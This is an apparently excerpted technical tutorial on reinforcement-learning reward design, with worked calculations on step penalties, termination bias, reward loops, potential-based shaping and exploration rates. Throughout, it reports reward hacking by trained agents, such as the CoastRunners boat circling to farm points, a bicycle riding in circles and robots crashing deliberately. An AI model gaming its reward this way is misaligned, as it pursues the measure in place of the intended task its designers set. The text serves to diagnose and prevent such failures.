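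Penalties of −0.02, −0.04 and −0.1 each produce a different attitude to risk, although a designer might regard them as interchangeable small penalties. None of these policies is the result of a learning failure.

### A delivery robot that pays for waiting

Suppose the delivery robot also loses 0.1 for each step it stands still, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The designer might add this penalty to discourage idling. Idling for the whole episode now returns −10 instead of 0. With the original collision penalty of 50, attempting the delivery has a higher expected return than idling as long as the collision risk is below 18/59, or about 31%, compared with 13.6% before.

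The waiting cost also makes a deliberate collision more attractive. If the collision penalty is D, driving into a shelf on the first step returns −0.1 − D. This is better than idling when

−0.1 − D > −10, or D < 9.9

At D = 50 the robot has no reason to crash on purpose. At D = 5, a deliberate collision returns −5.1, and idling is the worst of the three options. An attempted delivery still returns 8 if it succeeds and −6 if it fails on the tenth move. If it fails with probability q, its expected return is 8 − 14q, which is worse than crashing on purpose when q exceeds 13.1/14, or about 94%.

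An untrained robot may well fail 94% of the time, so it could learn to crash at once before it has learned to deliver anything, much like the agent in Irpan's account that walked out of bounds. To rule out a deliberate crash as an escape from waiting, the penalty D for ending the episode must exceed the total penalty for the waiting it avoids. If each step of waiting is penalised by c and the limit is T steps, this means D > c(T − 1). If a designer raised the limit to 1,000 steps and kept c at 0.1, D would have to exceed 99.9.

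### Theorems about death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a related result for AIμ, an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected return. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. In their model, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of dying. Death adds nothing to the return, so its value is 0 even though nobody assigned it one.

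If rewards are bounded and never negative, as in the usual range of 0 to 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, as when the designer shifts the range to between −1 and 0, the agent takes such an action whenever one exists. Both theorems hold because dying is worth 0, which is less than any positive return and more than any negative one. The first theorem assumes that at least one action has a non-zero value. The second needs rewards strictly below 0, because an agent that could collect exactly 0 forever would have no reason to prefer death.

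The second theorem gives a more extreme result than the grid world, where a slightly negative step reward only makes the robot hurry towards a positive reward. An agent that receives only negative rewards has no reason to stay alive. Both theorems also assume that the agent knows its environment. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, a related agent that has to learn about its environment, can behave differently. It never observes its own death, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that it is safe, and its estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends towards zero.

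They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. The theorems are more useful as a warning that death implicitly has a reward of zero. If the designer instead models death as a state with its own reward, adding the same constant to every reward, including that one, doesn't change the agent's preferences.

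### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The same unstated zero caused practical problems in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without a hand-written reward function. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability x that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with x.

Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − x), which is never negative, and log x, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that both bias the agent's behaviour. The first rewards the agent for every step, which discourages it from finishing the episode (survival bias). The second penalises every step, so the agent tends to end the episode early (termination bias).

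Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert moves straight to the goal in two steps. Under an ideal discriminator's rewards, the first step earns about 0.30 and the second about 0.48, for a return of 0.77 at γ = 0.99. An agent that goes back to the start once before finishing earns about 0 for the backward step but collects the 0.30 twice, for a return of 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the first step's reward were less than about 2% of the final step's.

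The same bias can make an algorithm look better than it is on tasks where the aim is to stay alive. Kostrikov and colleagues tested an untrained discriminator that always output x = 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

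*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of diagnostic tasks for this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The tasks differ only in their reward, which is always +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. This constant shift changes the best policy from staying to leaving. Of three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third had the opposite pattern. A researcher comparing them on only one task could easily have mistaken a bias towards staying or leaving for a difference in skill.

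### Proposed repairs and later results

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed that a finished episode continue in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and that the discriminator learn a reward for being in that state. If the expert usually finishes its episodes, this reward is high and the agent no longer gains by delaying the end.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, pointed out a weakness in this repair. The agent enters the same absorbing state whether the episode ends in success or failure. They preferred a reward that can take either sign, log x − log(1 − x), so that steps unlike the expert's receive a negative reward and the agent gains nothing by going round in circles.

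They supported this with an idealised calculation. Suppose that the discriminator gives a reward of R for an expert action and 0 for any other, and that the agent is one step from finishing. Finishing gives a return of R, while alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one gives γR + γ³R + …, or γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. Looping is at least as good when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ about 0.618, and nearly all discount factors used in practice are higher than that. If a wrong action gives a reward of −R instead, looping is never better.

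They then compared the rewards on small grid tasks, with these success rates:

| Reward | Reach the only exit | Open the red door out of four | Cross a room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Either sign | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Opening any of the four doors ends the second task, and touching lava ends the third. Each figure comes from only 60 episodes, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of the absorbing-state method with a different learning algorithm. The positive reward clearly fails in all three tasks, but the gap between the negative and two-signed rewards is less certain.

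The two-signed reward does not work well on every task. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The standard positive formula came close to or exceeded the expert's score on all six, while the two-signed formula scored about zero on three and poorly on a fourth. One reason may be that an untrained agent's actions are easy to tell from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues had noted that the two-signed reward is then mostly negative, so the agent learns to end the episode before it learns anything else.

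Wang and Li concluded that termination bias is much more common than survival bias, but none of their six tasks favours finishing early, which limits that conclusion. The results do fit the constant-shift argument well. All eight formulas succeeded on the two tasks with fixed-length episodes, a running robot and a reaching arm, and every failure was on one of the four tasks where a fall can end the episode.

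Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, tested the effect of shifting every reward by a constant. In one task, agents balanced a double pendulum for a reward of up to 10 per step. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive, and trained agents with two algorithms that treated the value after termination as zero. On one simulator, the two algorithms' average scores fell from about 5,500 and 8,700 to about 36. Adding 10 to the rewards of a reaching task also made agents worse at it.

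Kobayashi says these shifts don't change the best policy in theory. By the derivation above, that is guaranteed only if episode length doesn't depend on the policy, but here the episode ends early when the pendulum falls. The drop in scores may therefore reflect a changed incentive as well as a learning problem.

A physical robot showed the same pattern. It hung from a bar and had to swing with its joints in step, and an episode ended in failure if its motors drew too much current. The reward was always negative, so when the value after termination was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible. Kobayashi's repair deliberately underestimates the value of terminal states, which works like an extra penalty for ending the episode. The robot learned to swing properly only with this repair, though each method had just three training runs. The repair can slow learning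 when success ends the episode, because it penalises that ending too.

### Time limits

An episode can also end because time runs out, and this needs different treatment. Many algorithms update their estimate of a state's value towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next state. At a terminal state, they omit the next state's estimate. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that whether to omit it at a time limit depends on why the limit exists.

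If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should receive no reward after it, but it needs to know how much time is left. In one example, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump for +1 into a trap that gives −1 per step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, which an agent cannot learn without knowing the remaining time. On Hopper, agents that knew the remaining time learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance. An agent trained with neither that information nor discounting learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

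If the time limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should keep the estimated value of the state where the episode was cut off. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the change, especially for a simulated four-legged robot and HalfCheetah, and notes that researchers often don't document this detail.

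The distinction also affects calculations on paper. For the delivery robot, idling has a return of −10 if the 100-step limit is part of the task and there is no discounting. If the limit is only a training convenience, idling goes on forever and has a return of −0.1/(1 − γ), which is −2 at γ = 0.95 and −10 at γ = 0.99. A deliberate crash therefore beats idling if the collision penalty is below 1.9 at γ = 0.95, or below 9.9 at γ = 0.99.

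### Shifting the rewards as a test

A designer can use the constant-shift formula as a quick test by recording each candidate behaviour's expected return and expected episode length, then solving for the constant at which each alternative overtakes the intended behaviour in expected return. If that constant is small compared with the ordinary step rewards, the ranking depends heavily on the designer's choice of zero point for the rewards.

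For the original delivery robot, with free waiting, a collision penalty of 50, a collision risk of 5% and a limit of 100 steps, the test gives:

| Behaviour | Expected return | Expected steps | Constant at which it ties with the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the delivery | 5.05 | 19.5 | – |
| Idle until the limit | 0 | 100 | +0.063 |
| Collide on the first step | −50.1 | 1 | −2.98 |

The designer would have to subtract almost 3 from every reward to make a deliberate crash attractive. But adding 0.07 to every reward, which is less than the penalty for a single move, makes idling the better choice. A small bonus for staying upright or keeping the battery charged could have this effect by accident. A penalty of 0.1 for each step of waiting raises the amount that must be added before idling becomes the better choice from 0.063 to 0.187.

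In a small task, the designer can instead rerun value iteration with all rewards shifted up and then down, and see whether the best policy changes. In a larger task, the designer can estimate the averages from sampled episodes of existing policies. Retraining an agent on the shifted rewards is less informative, because its behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the incentive. A change in the best policy is not necessarily a fault, since a task may need a penalty for delay, but it means the designer has to choose the step reward and the reward for each kind of ending together.

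## Rewards that can be collected again and again

A positive reward on every step gives the agent an incentive to delay, wherever it is. A reward for a specific event, such as passing a checkpoint or moving closer to the goal, has the same effect if the agent can repeat the event. Knox and colleagues point out that catastrophic loopholes in the research literature often involve agents that travel in literal circles, collecting reward on each lap without making lasting progress.

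### The loop check

To check for this, the designer looks for a cycle (a sequence of moves that starts and ends in the same state) and adds up the reward for completing it once. The designer then compares the value of repeating the cycle forever with the value of finishing the task.

Suppose that a lap takes L steps and pays r on its last step. The payments arrive on steps L, 2L, 3L and so on, so the value of looping is

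γᴸ⁻¹r + γ²ᴸ⁻¹r + γ³ᴸ⁻¹r + … = γᴸ⁻¹r / (1 − γᴸ)

A goal that gives reward g on the nth step has a discounted value of γⁿ⁻¹g. If several steps of the lap give reward, the discounted sum of reward over one lap replaces γᴸ⁻¹r in the formula. Jena and colleagues compare finishing with alternating between a wrong action and a right one, which is the case L = 2.

Suppose a goal worth +10 is eight moves away, as in Jueng's grid but with no step penalty. The designer adds a checkpoint worth +1 that the agent can pass once every four moves.

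| Discount factor γ | Value of looping | Value of going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.12 | 4.78 |
| 0.95 | 4.62 | 6.98 |
| 0.97 | 7.96 | 8.08 |
| 0.99 | 24.62 | 9.32 |

The two values are equal at γ ≈ 0.971, and looping has the higher value above that. A designer who checked the reward function at γ = 0.95, and later raised the discount factor past 0.971 to make the agent more far-sighted, would create an incentive to loop without changing the reward function. Looping also has the higher value when γ is below about 0.58, because the agent then gives almost no weight to a reward eight moves away.

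The same comparison shows whether one extra lap is worthwhile. If finishing from some point on the cycle is worth V, then doing one lap first is worth γᴸ⁻¹r + γᴸV, which exceeds V exactly when V is less than the value of looping forever. With a time limit, the agent can loop for most of the episode and still finish just before it ends. If the limit is 100 steps and there is no discounting, the agent in the example has time for 23 laps before it heads for the goal, for a return of 33 instead of 10. Without discounting, any lap with a positive total reward increases the return if there is time for it, however small r is.

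### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the boat-racing case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training agents on video games, including CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

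The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. This is more useful for diagnosis than the comparison with human players, because an agent could also outscore people by racing better. If circling in the lagoon scores more than completing the course, the reward function incentivises circling, and better training would not fix the problem.

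In the loop check, r would be the points for the three targets and L the time they take to reappear. The post gives neither figure, but a designer who knew that the targets reappear would have had reason to do this calculation. If the targets had stayed down, the boat's second lap would have started from a different state, with nothing left to collect.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of the circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. If the reward had been proportional to the distance gained,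 each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius would have earned the reward for 60 metres of progress.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with four states in a row, followed by a goal. The move into the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. The designer then adds 3 to each −1 move towards the goal, so a move forward earns +2 while a move back still earns −1. A round trip between two neighbouring states now earns +1 instead of −2. Without discounting, enough round trips will outscore any finite goal reward. With discounting, going to the goal from the far end of the row remains better until the discount factor γ reaches about 0.995.

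Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move back removes the gain. The round trip then yields 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the bicycle's circling motivated their result. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that might estimate how close it is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

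F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent trains on the original reward plus F. In the row of four states, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes and the route drops out. In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The expected return of every policy then changes by the same amount:

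J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, including the ranking of the bad ones.

The same argument applies from any state onwards. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same number from the value of every action in s, so the best action stays the same. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose initial Q estimates have Φ added to them. A potential therefore works like a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent can later correct from experience.

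Around a cycle of L steps that starts and ends at s₀, the shaping rewards add up to −(1 − γᴸ)Φ(s₀). This sum is zero without discounting, but slightly positive with discounting and a negative potential, so the cycle looks profitable. Repeating the cycle forever divides the sum by 1 − γᴸ and gives −Φ(s₀), which is also what shaping adds to every other policy that starts there. When γ is below 1, a positive total around a cycle therefore does not by itself show that the reward function is faulty, and the designer still has to compare the return from looping with the return from finishing.

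### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus will do harm in at least one task, but not necessarily in every task. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, for instance, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) rewarded agents for re-entering known tiles, but set the bonus too low to change the best policy.

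*Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, calls the necessity result a partial converse because it relies on an assumption about the transition probabilities, which later work has weakened. The notes also credit Evan Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the sufficiency half.

A designer who uses a different kind of bonus has to argue that it is harmless in the task at hand. Knox and colleagues found no such argument for any of the shaped driving rewards they examined closely.

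Even a bonus that appears to have the right form can fail. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how researchers proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential that depends on the state, action and time. Seven years later, other researchers showed that this conversion could change the best policy.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

If an episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the return. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each transition subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no transition follows the last one to subtract its potential. The potential must therefore be zero in every terminal state, because otherwise the leftover term rewards some endings more than others.

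Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a potential equal to the number of moves it has completed along its route, and ignores discounting. Without the zero rule, a delivery leaves a bonus of 20 and a collision on the tenth move leaves a bonus of 10. An attempt now returns 28 if it succeeds and −41 if it fails, so it beats idling whenever the collision risk is below 28/69, or about 41%. Before shaping, that threshold was 13.6%. The zero rule sets the potential to zero at both endings, so the last move cancels the bonus accumulated along the way and the threshold returns to 13.6%.

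When only reaching the goal is rewarded, setting terminal potentials to zero gives every failed episode the same return, whether the agent nearly succeeded or never got started. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves terminal potentials non-zero for this reason, accepting a possible change in the best policy for faster learning. That may be reasonable during training, but the designer then has to compare the returns again with the shaping included.

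### A distance bonus in two versions

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared a faulty distance bonus with correct ones. Agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to the opposite corner through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, less a small time penalty, and touching lava ended the episode with no reward. Episodes were limited to 324 steps, and the discount factor γ was 0.99.

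The straight-line potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance of about 8.5 cells, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Like the bicycle reward, the faulty bonus rewards the agent for any increase in this potential and ignores any decrease. A step straight towards the goal earns about 0.118. Each round trip between two cells takes six actions, including turns, so repeating it forever earns a discounted total of 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0.

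The table extends their calculation to an agent six cells from the goal in a straight line, with a clear path and no time limit. The total reward for going to the goal includes about 0.92 for completing the task.

| Bonus | Back and forth forever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for progress and ignores retreat | 2.01 | 1.61 |
| Potential-based, zero at the goal | 0.71 | 1.62 |

Going back and forth has the higher return under the faulty bonus. With the potential-based version, shaping adds 0.71 to the return of both behaviours, so which one has the higher return depends only on the task reward. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with a faulty bonus of this kind.

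The check has to use the same discount factor as the shaping formula. For example, if the potential is based on the length of the shortest walkable path, an agent that turns on the spot at the start until time runs out earns 0.01 per step, because the potential there is −1. Its undiscounted rewards total 3.24, compared with about 2.05 for a success in 20 steps. With discounting at 0.99, the totals are about 0.96 and 1.78. A designer who looked only at undiscounted totals in a training log would wrongly conclude that the shaping rewards idling.

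Even correct shaping can make an agent die more often while it learns. With these potentials, stepping into lava halfway along the route earns about +0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The total shaping reward is the same however the episode ends, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent also responds to immediate rewards, and the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

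Correct shaping did not always prevent looping either. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning, while the straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. On the wall task, however, some agents with a narrow field of view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised instead of rewarded, but the loops remained. These agents had failed to learn, like those that fell into the +5 pit in Jueng's grid, so looping alone does not prove that a profitable cycle exists.

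### One-time bonuses and exploration bonuses

A designer can also prevent looping by rewarding each milestone only once. The state must then record which milestones the agent has reached, because the same position has a different value before and after the reward is collected. Ng and colleagues tested such a task, in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. According to Klassen, they expanded the state to track the flags and based the potential on how many remained.

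Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, a large enough bonus for picking up a key would send the agent on a detour to fetch a key it doesn't need.

In one study, language models wrote shaping rewards for small grid tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. One of the two main failures in their first attempts was "reward flooding", where shaping reward can build up without the agent completing the task. In a task with a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with a reward function written in one attempt. Results varied widely between runs, and these averages don't isolate the effect of flooding.

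Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, raise the same problem. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that two widely studied bonuses, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and may therefore change the best policy. NovelD gives a bonus only for the first visit to an observation in each episode, so an agent cannot collect it repeatedly by going in circles. However, NovelD can still reward an agent for visiting many places that have nothing to do with the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts exploration bonuses to potential-based form, with the potential set to zero at the last step of the episode.

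### Wrong outcomes and cycles that are hard to find

A reward function with no profitable cycle can still measure the wrong thing. The robot arm in Irpan's example earned its reward by tipping a block over, which involves no loop. Potential-based shaping doesn't help in such cases, because it preserves the original reward's ranking, including any mistakes. In the roundabout task, shaping with zero potential at the end would still leave a crash scoring 651.5 points more than a parked car.

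Cycles are also hard to list when the states are images or text. The agent steering the boat in the lagoon probably never received exactly the same screen twice, because the other boats and the fires kept changing. An agent that keeps reopening a web page has a longer history each time, so an exact comparison of states finds no repetition. The designer has to decide which differences to ignore, and that choice may hide a real cycle or create a false one.

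One response is to ensure that no cycle can yield a net gain in reward, which removes the need to list the cycles. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision language model to supply the potential. The potential may be wrong, but it still preserves the ranking of policies as long as it is zero in terminal states. This holds even if the potential changes during training. However, Bahrpeyma finds that theory gives limited guidance on how changing shaping rewards interact with approximate value estimates and with stored experience from earlier in training.

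Researchers who train language models often give up the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on web navigation, argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments where the true potentials are unknown. The guarantee holds for any potential, though, and a poor one mainly slows learning, so this reason is weaker than it sounds. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping only as a model of what a good step-by-step reward should look like, and claims no formal guarantee from it. Because rewards like these lack the guarantee, they still need to be checked for loops that an agent could repeat to collect more reward.

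When nobody can list the cycles, training statistics provide a rougher test. Wang and colleagues flag a reward function when the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time. They describe this as a working rule, not proof of reward hacking. The rule also needs a clear record of success, which simulated running and hopping tasks lack. Success-based warnings produced false alarms on those tasks, so the researchers looked at the trend in returns instead.

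## How exploration decides whether an agent learns to act or to idle

An agent can learn only from what it has tried, and most learning algorithms make it try new things by adding randomness to its choices. In ε-greedy exploration, the simplest method, the agent takes a random action on a fraction ε of its steps and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. Although the exploration rate ε is not part of the reward function, it can determine whether the trained agent attempts the task or idles.

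Frequent random steps can make a risky task not worth attempting. An agent that explores too little can fail to discover the goal, while one that explores more can find a loophole. Each of these effects has an exploration threshold, the amount of exploration at which training starts to produce different behaviour. In simple cases, a designer can estimate this threshold before training.

### Ten steps beside a drop

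Suppose an agent has to walk ten steps along the edge of a drop. It receives +10 for getting across and −50 for falling, which ends the episode. Waiting at the start, where random steps are harmless, gives 0. Along the edge, one of the four moves leads over it, so a random step has a 1-in-4 chance of causing a fall. For simplicity, we assume the other random moves don't slow the agent down, and we ignore discounting.

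On each step, the agent falls with probability ε/4. It therefore crosses safely with probability p = (1 − ε/4)¹⁰, and crossing has an expected return of

J(cross) = 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

This equals the return from waiting when p = 5/6. Solving (1 − ε/4)¹⁰ = 5/6 gives ε ≈ 7.2%.

| Exploration rate ε | Chance of a safe crossing | Expected return of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 97.5% | 8.5 |
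| 5% | 88.2% | 2.9 |
| 7.2% | 83.3% | 0 |
| 10% | 77.6% | −3.4 |
| 20% | 59.9% | −14.1 |

More generally, suppose that success gives G, failure costs D, waiting gives 0, and the route has n exposed steps on which a random action is fatal with probability f. The threshold is then

ε* = [1 − (D/(G + D))^(1/n)] / f

Doubling the length of the path to 20 steps halves the threshold to 3.6%. A fall penalty of 10 raises it to 26.8%, and a penalty of 500 lowers it to 0.8%. None of these changes affects an agent that never acts at random, because crossing still returns 10 and waiting still returns 0. A designer who raises the penalty to 500 as a precaution may see no change in these returns but end up with an agent that waits, even at an exploration rate of 1%.

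Waiting above the threshold is sensible if the agent will keep taking random steps after training. It is a fault if the designer plans to switch exploration off, because the agent has then learned to avoid a danger that will no longer exist.

Many designers reduce ε gradually, so the agent crosses the threshold during training. Leike and colleagues did this for one of their two algorithms, lowering ε linearly from 100% to 1% over 900,000 steps in most of their environments. In the drop task, that schedule would keep ε above 7.2% for the first 843,000 steps. An agent that had learned to wait by then would make few random attempts that could correct its estimates.

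### Learners that include their own random steps

The threshold applies only if the learning algorithm takes the agent's random steps into account. Q-learning does not. After the agent moves to a state s′ and receives a reward r, the algorithm adjusts its estimate for the previous action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a)

where the maximum is over all actions a. This assumes that the agent will take its best-rated action next, even if it is about to take a random one. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

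r + γQ(s′, a′)

Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items in each update. Because the next action, a′, is sometimes random, Sarsa's estimates account for the reward the agent loses by exploring. Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, while Q-learning is off-policy because it evaluates a different one. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are usually on-policy too.

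In the drop task, given enough experience of crossing, Q-learning estimates the value of a crossing as 10 at any exploration rate. The agent therefore keeps crossing even at ε = 20%, where each attempt loses 14 points on average. Sarsa's estimates approach the values in the table, so the agent learns to wait when ε is above 7.2%.

The standard illustration is the cliff-walking task in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. An agent has to travel from the bottom left corner of a grid with four rows and twelve columns to the bottom right corner. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the cliff's edge. With ε at 10%, Q-learning learns this route, while Sarsa learns a 17-move route along the top of the grid.

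The agent takes a random step downwards on 2.5% of moves, so if it walks along the edge, it falls on about 22% of its crossings. These falls lose far more reward than the four extra moves in Sarsa's detour. Q-learning therefore earns less than Sarsa during training, although its route would be better if the random steps stopped. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both algorithms end up on the shortest route. Moving one row away from the edge adds two moves but already increases the expected reward at an exploration rate slightly below 1%.

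In cliff walking, a policy learned without accounting for the random steps is reckless only while those steps continue. Leike and colleagues designed a task in which the agent's own choice determines how many random steps it takes. The agent gets +50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and −1 for every step. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for +5, but this raises its exploration rate from a fixed 20% to 90%. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

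After drinking, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and in each of the other three with probability 0.225. On open floor, it advances only a tenth of a cell per step on average. The whisky's 5 points offset only five extra steps, so drinking has the lower expected return unless the gold is very close.

Leike and colleagues trained the same neural network agent with each of the two update rules. The Sarsa version learned to avoid the whisky. The Q-learning version drank it and earned less, because it valued the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. The reward function ranked the two behaviours correctly once the random steps were included, so this was a learning failure. The Q-learning agent also quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its updates used the rewards from three consecutive steps instead of one.

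Some behaviour works only because of exploration. In another of their tasks, the agent had to choose between two boxes while an adversary tried to predict its choice and put the reward in the other box, so the best response was to choose unpredictably. The Q-learning agent learned to push against a wall until a random step took it to one side. This worked reasonably well at first, but became a poor strategy as ε fell to 1% and random steps became rare. An observer could easily have thought the agent was idle, when it was using exploration to randomise its choice.

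A designer who compares returns on paper has to treat exploration the same way the algorithm does. For an on-policy learner, the calculation should add random steps to every candidate behaviour at the rate used in training. For Q-learning, leaving out the random steps gives a better prediction of which behaviour the agent will prefer, while including them predicts what it will earn during training.

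### Finding the goal

Too little exploration can also produce an idle agent, because the agent may never find out that the task has a reward. Suppose that reaching the goal takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and that one mistake spoils the episode. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, so it needs about a million episodes on average to see the reward once.

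*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) studies a task with this structure. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. Every move takes the diver one row down and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure worth +1 or a bomb worth −1, and the diver can open it only by moving right every time. Each move right along this route gives a reward of −0.01/N, for a total of −0.01. If the chest holds treasure, the best policy has a return of 0.99, compared with 0 for always going left.

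The reward function ranks the behaviours correctly, but the small penalty for going right deters the diver before it has seen the chest. Once an ε-greedy agent has learned about the penalty, it goes right only when it picks that move at random. With ε at 10%, the chance of this is 5% per step. An agent that has learned about the penalty in the first three cells gets past them in one episode out of 8,000, compared with one in eight for purely random play. An agent that doesn't deliberately explore may never open the chest.

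Longer training is a poor solution, because each additional row doubles the expected wait for an agent that chooses at random. At N = 50, the wait is about 10¹⁵ episodes. A better exploration method helps much more. Osband and colleagues show that an agent that assumes the chest contains treasure until it learns otherwise will find out within N episodes. Their own method randomly draws a plausible set of value estimates before each episode and follows them until the episode ends, which takes about 2N episodes on this task. Both methods make the agent persist with a penalised route for many steps to learn what is at the end.

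Designers should therefore estimate how many episodes the agent will need to reach the goal for the first time before they blame the reward. If random play reaches the goal once in a million episodes and training lasts 100,000 episodes, the agent will reach the goal in fewer than one training run in ten. Increasing the goal reward would not help, because its size has no effect until the agent receives it.

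### Penalties that stop exploration

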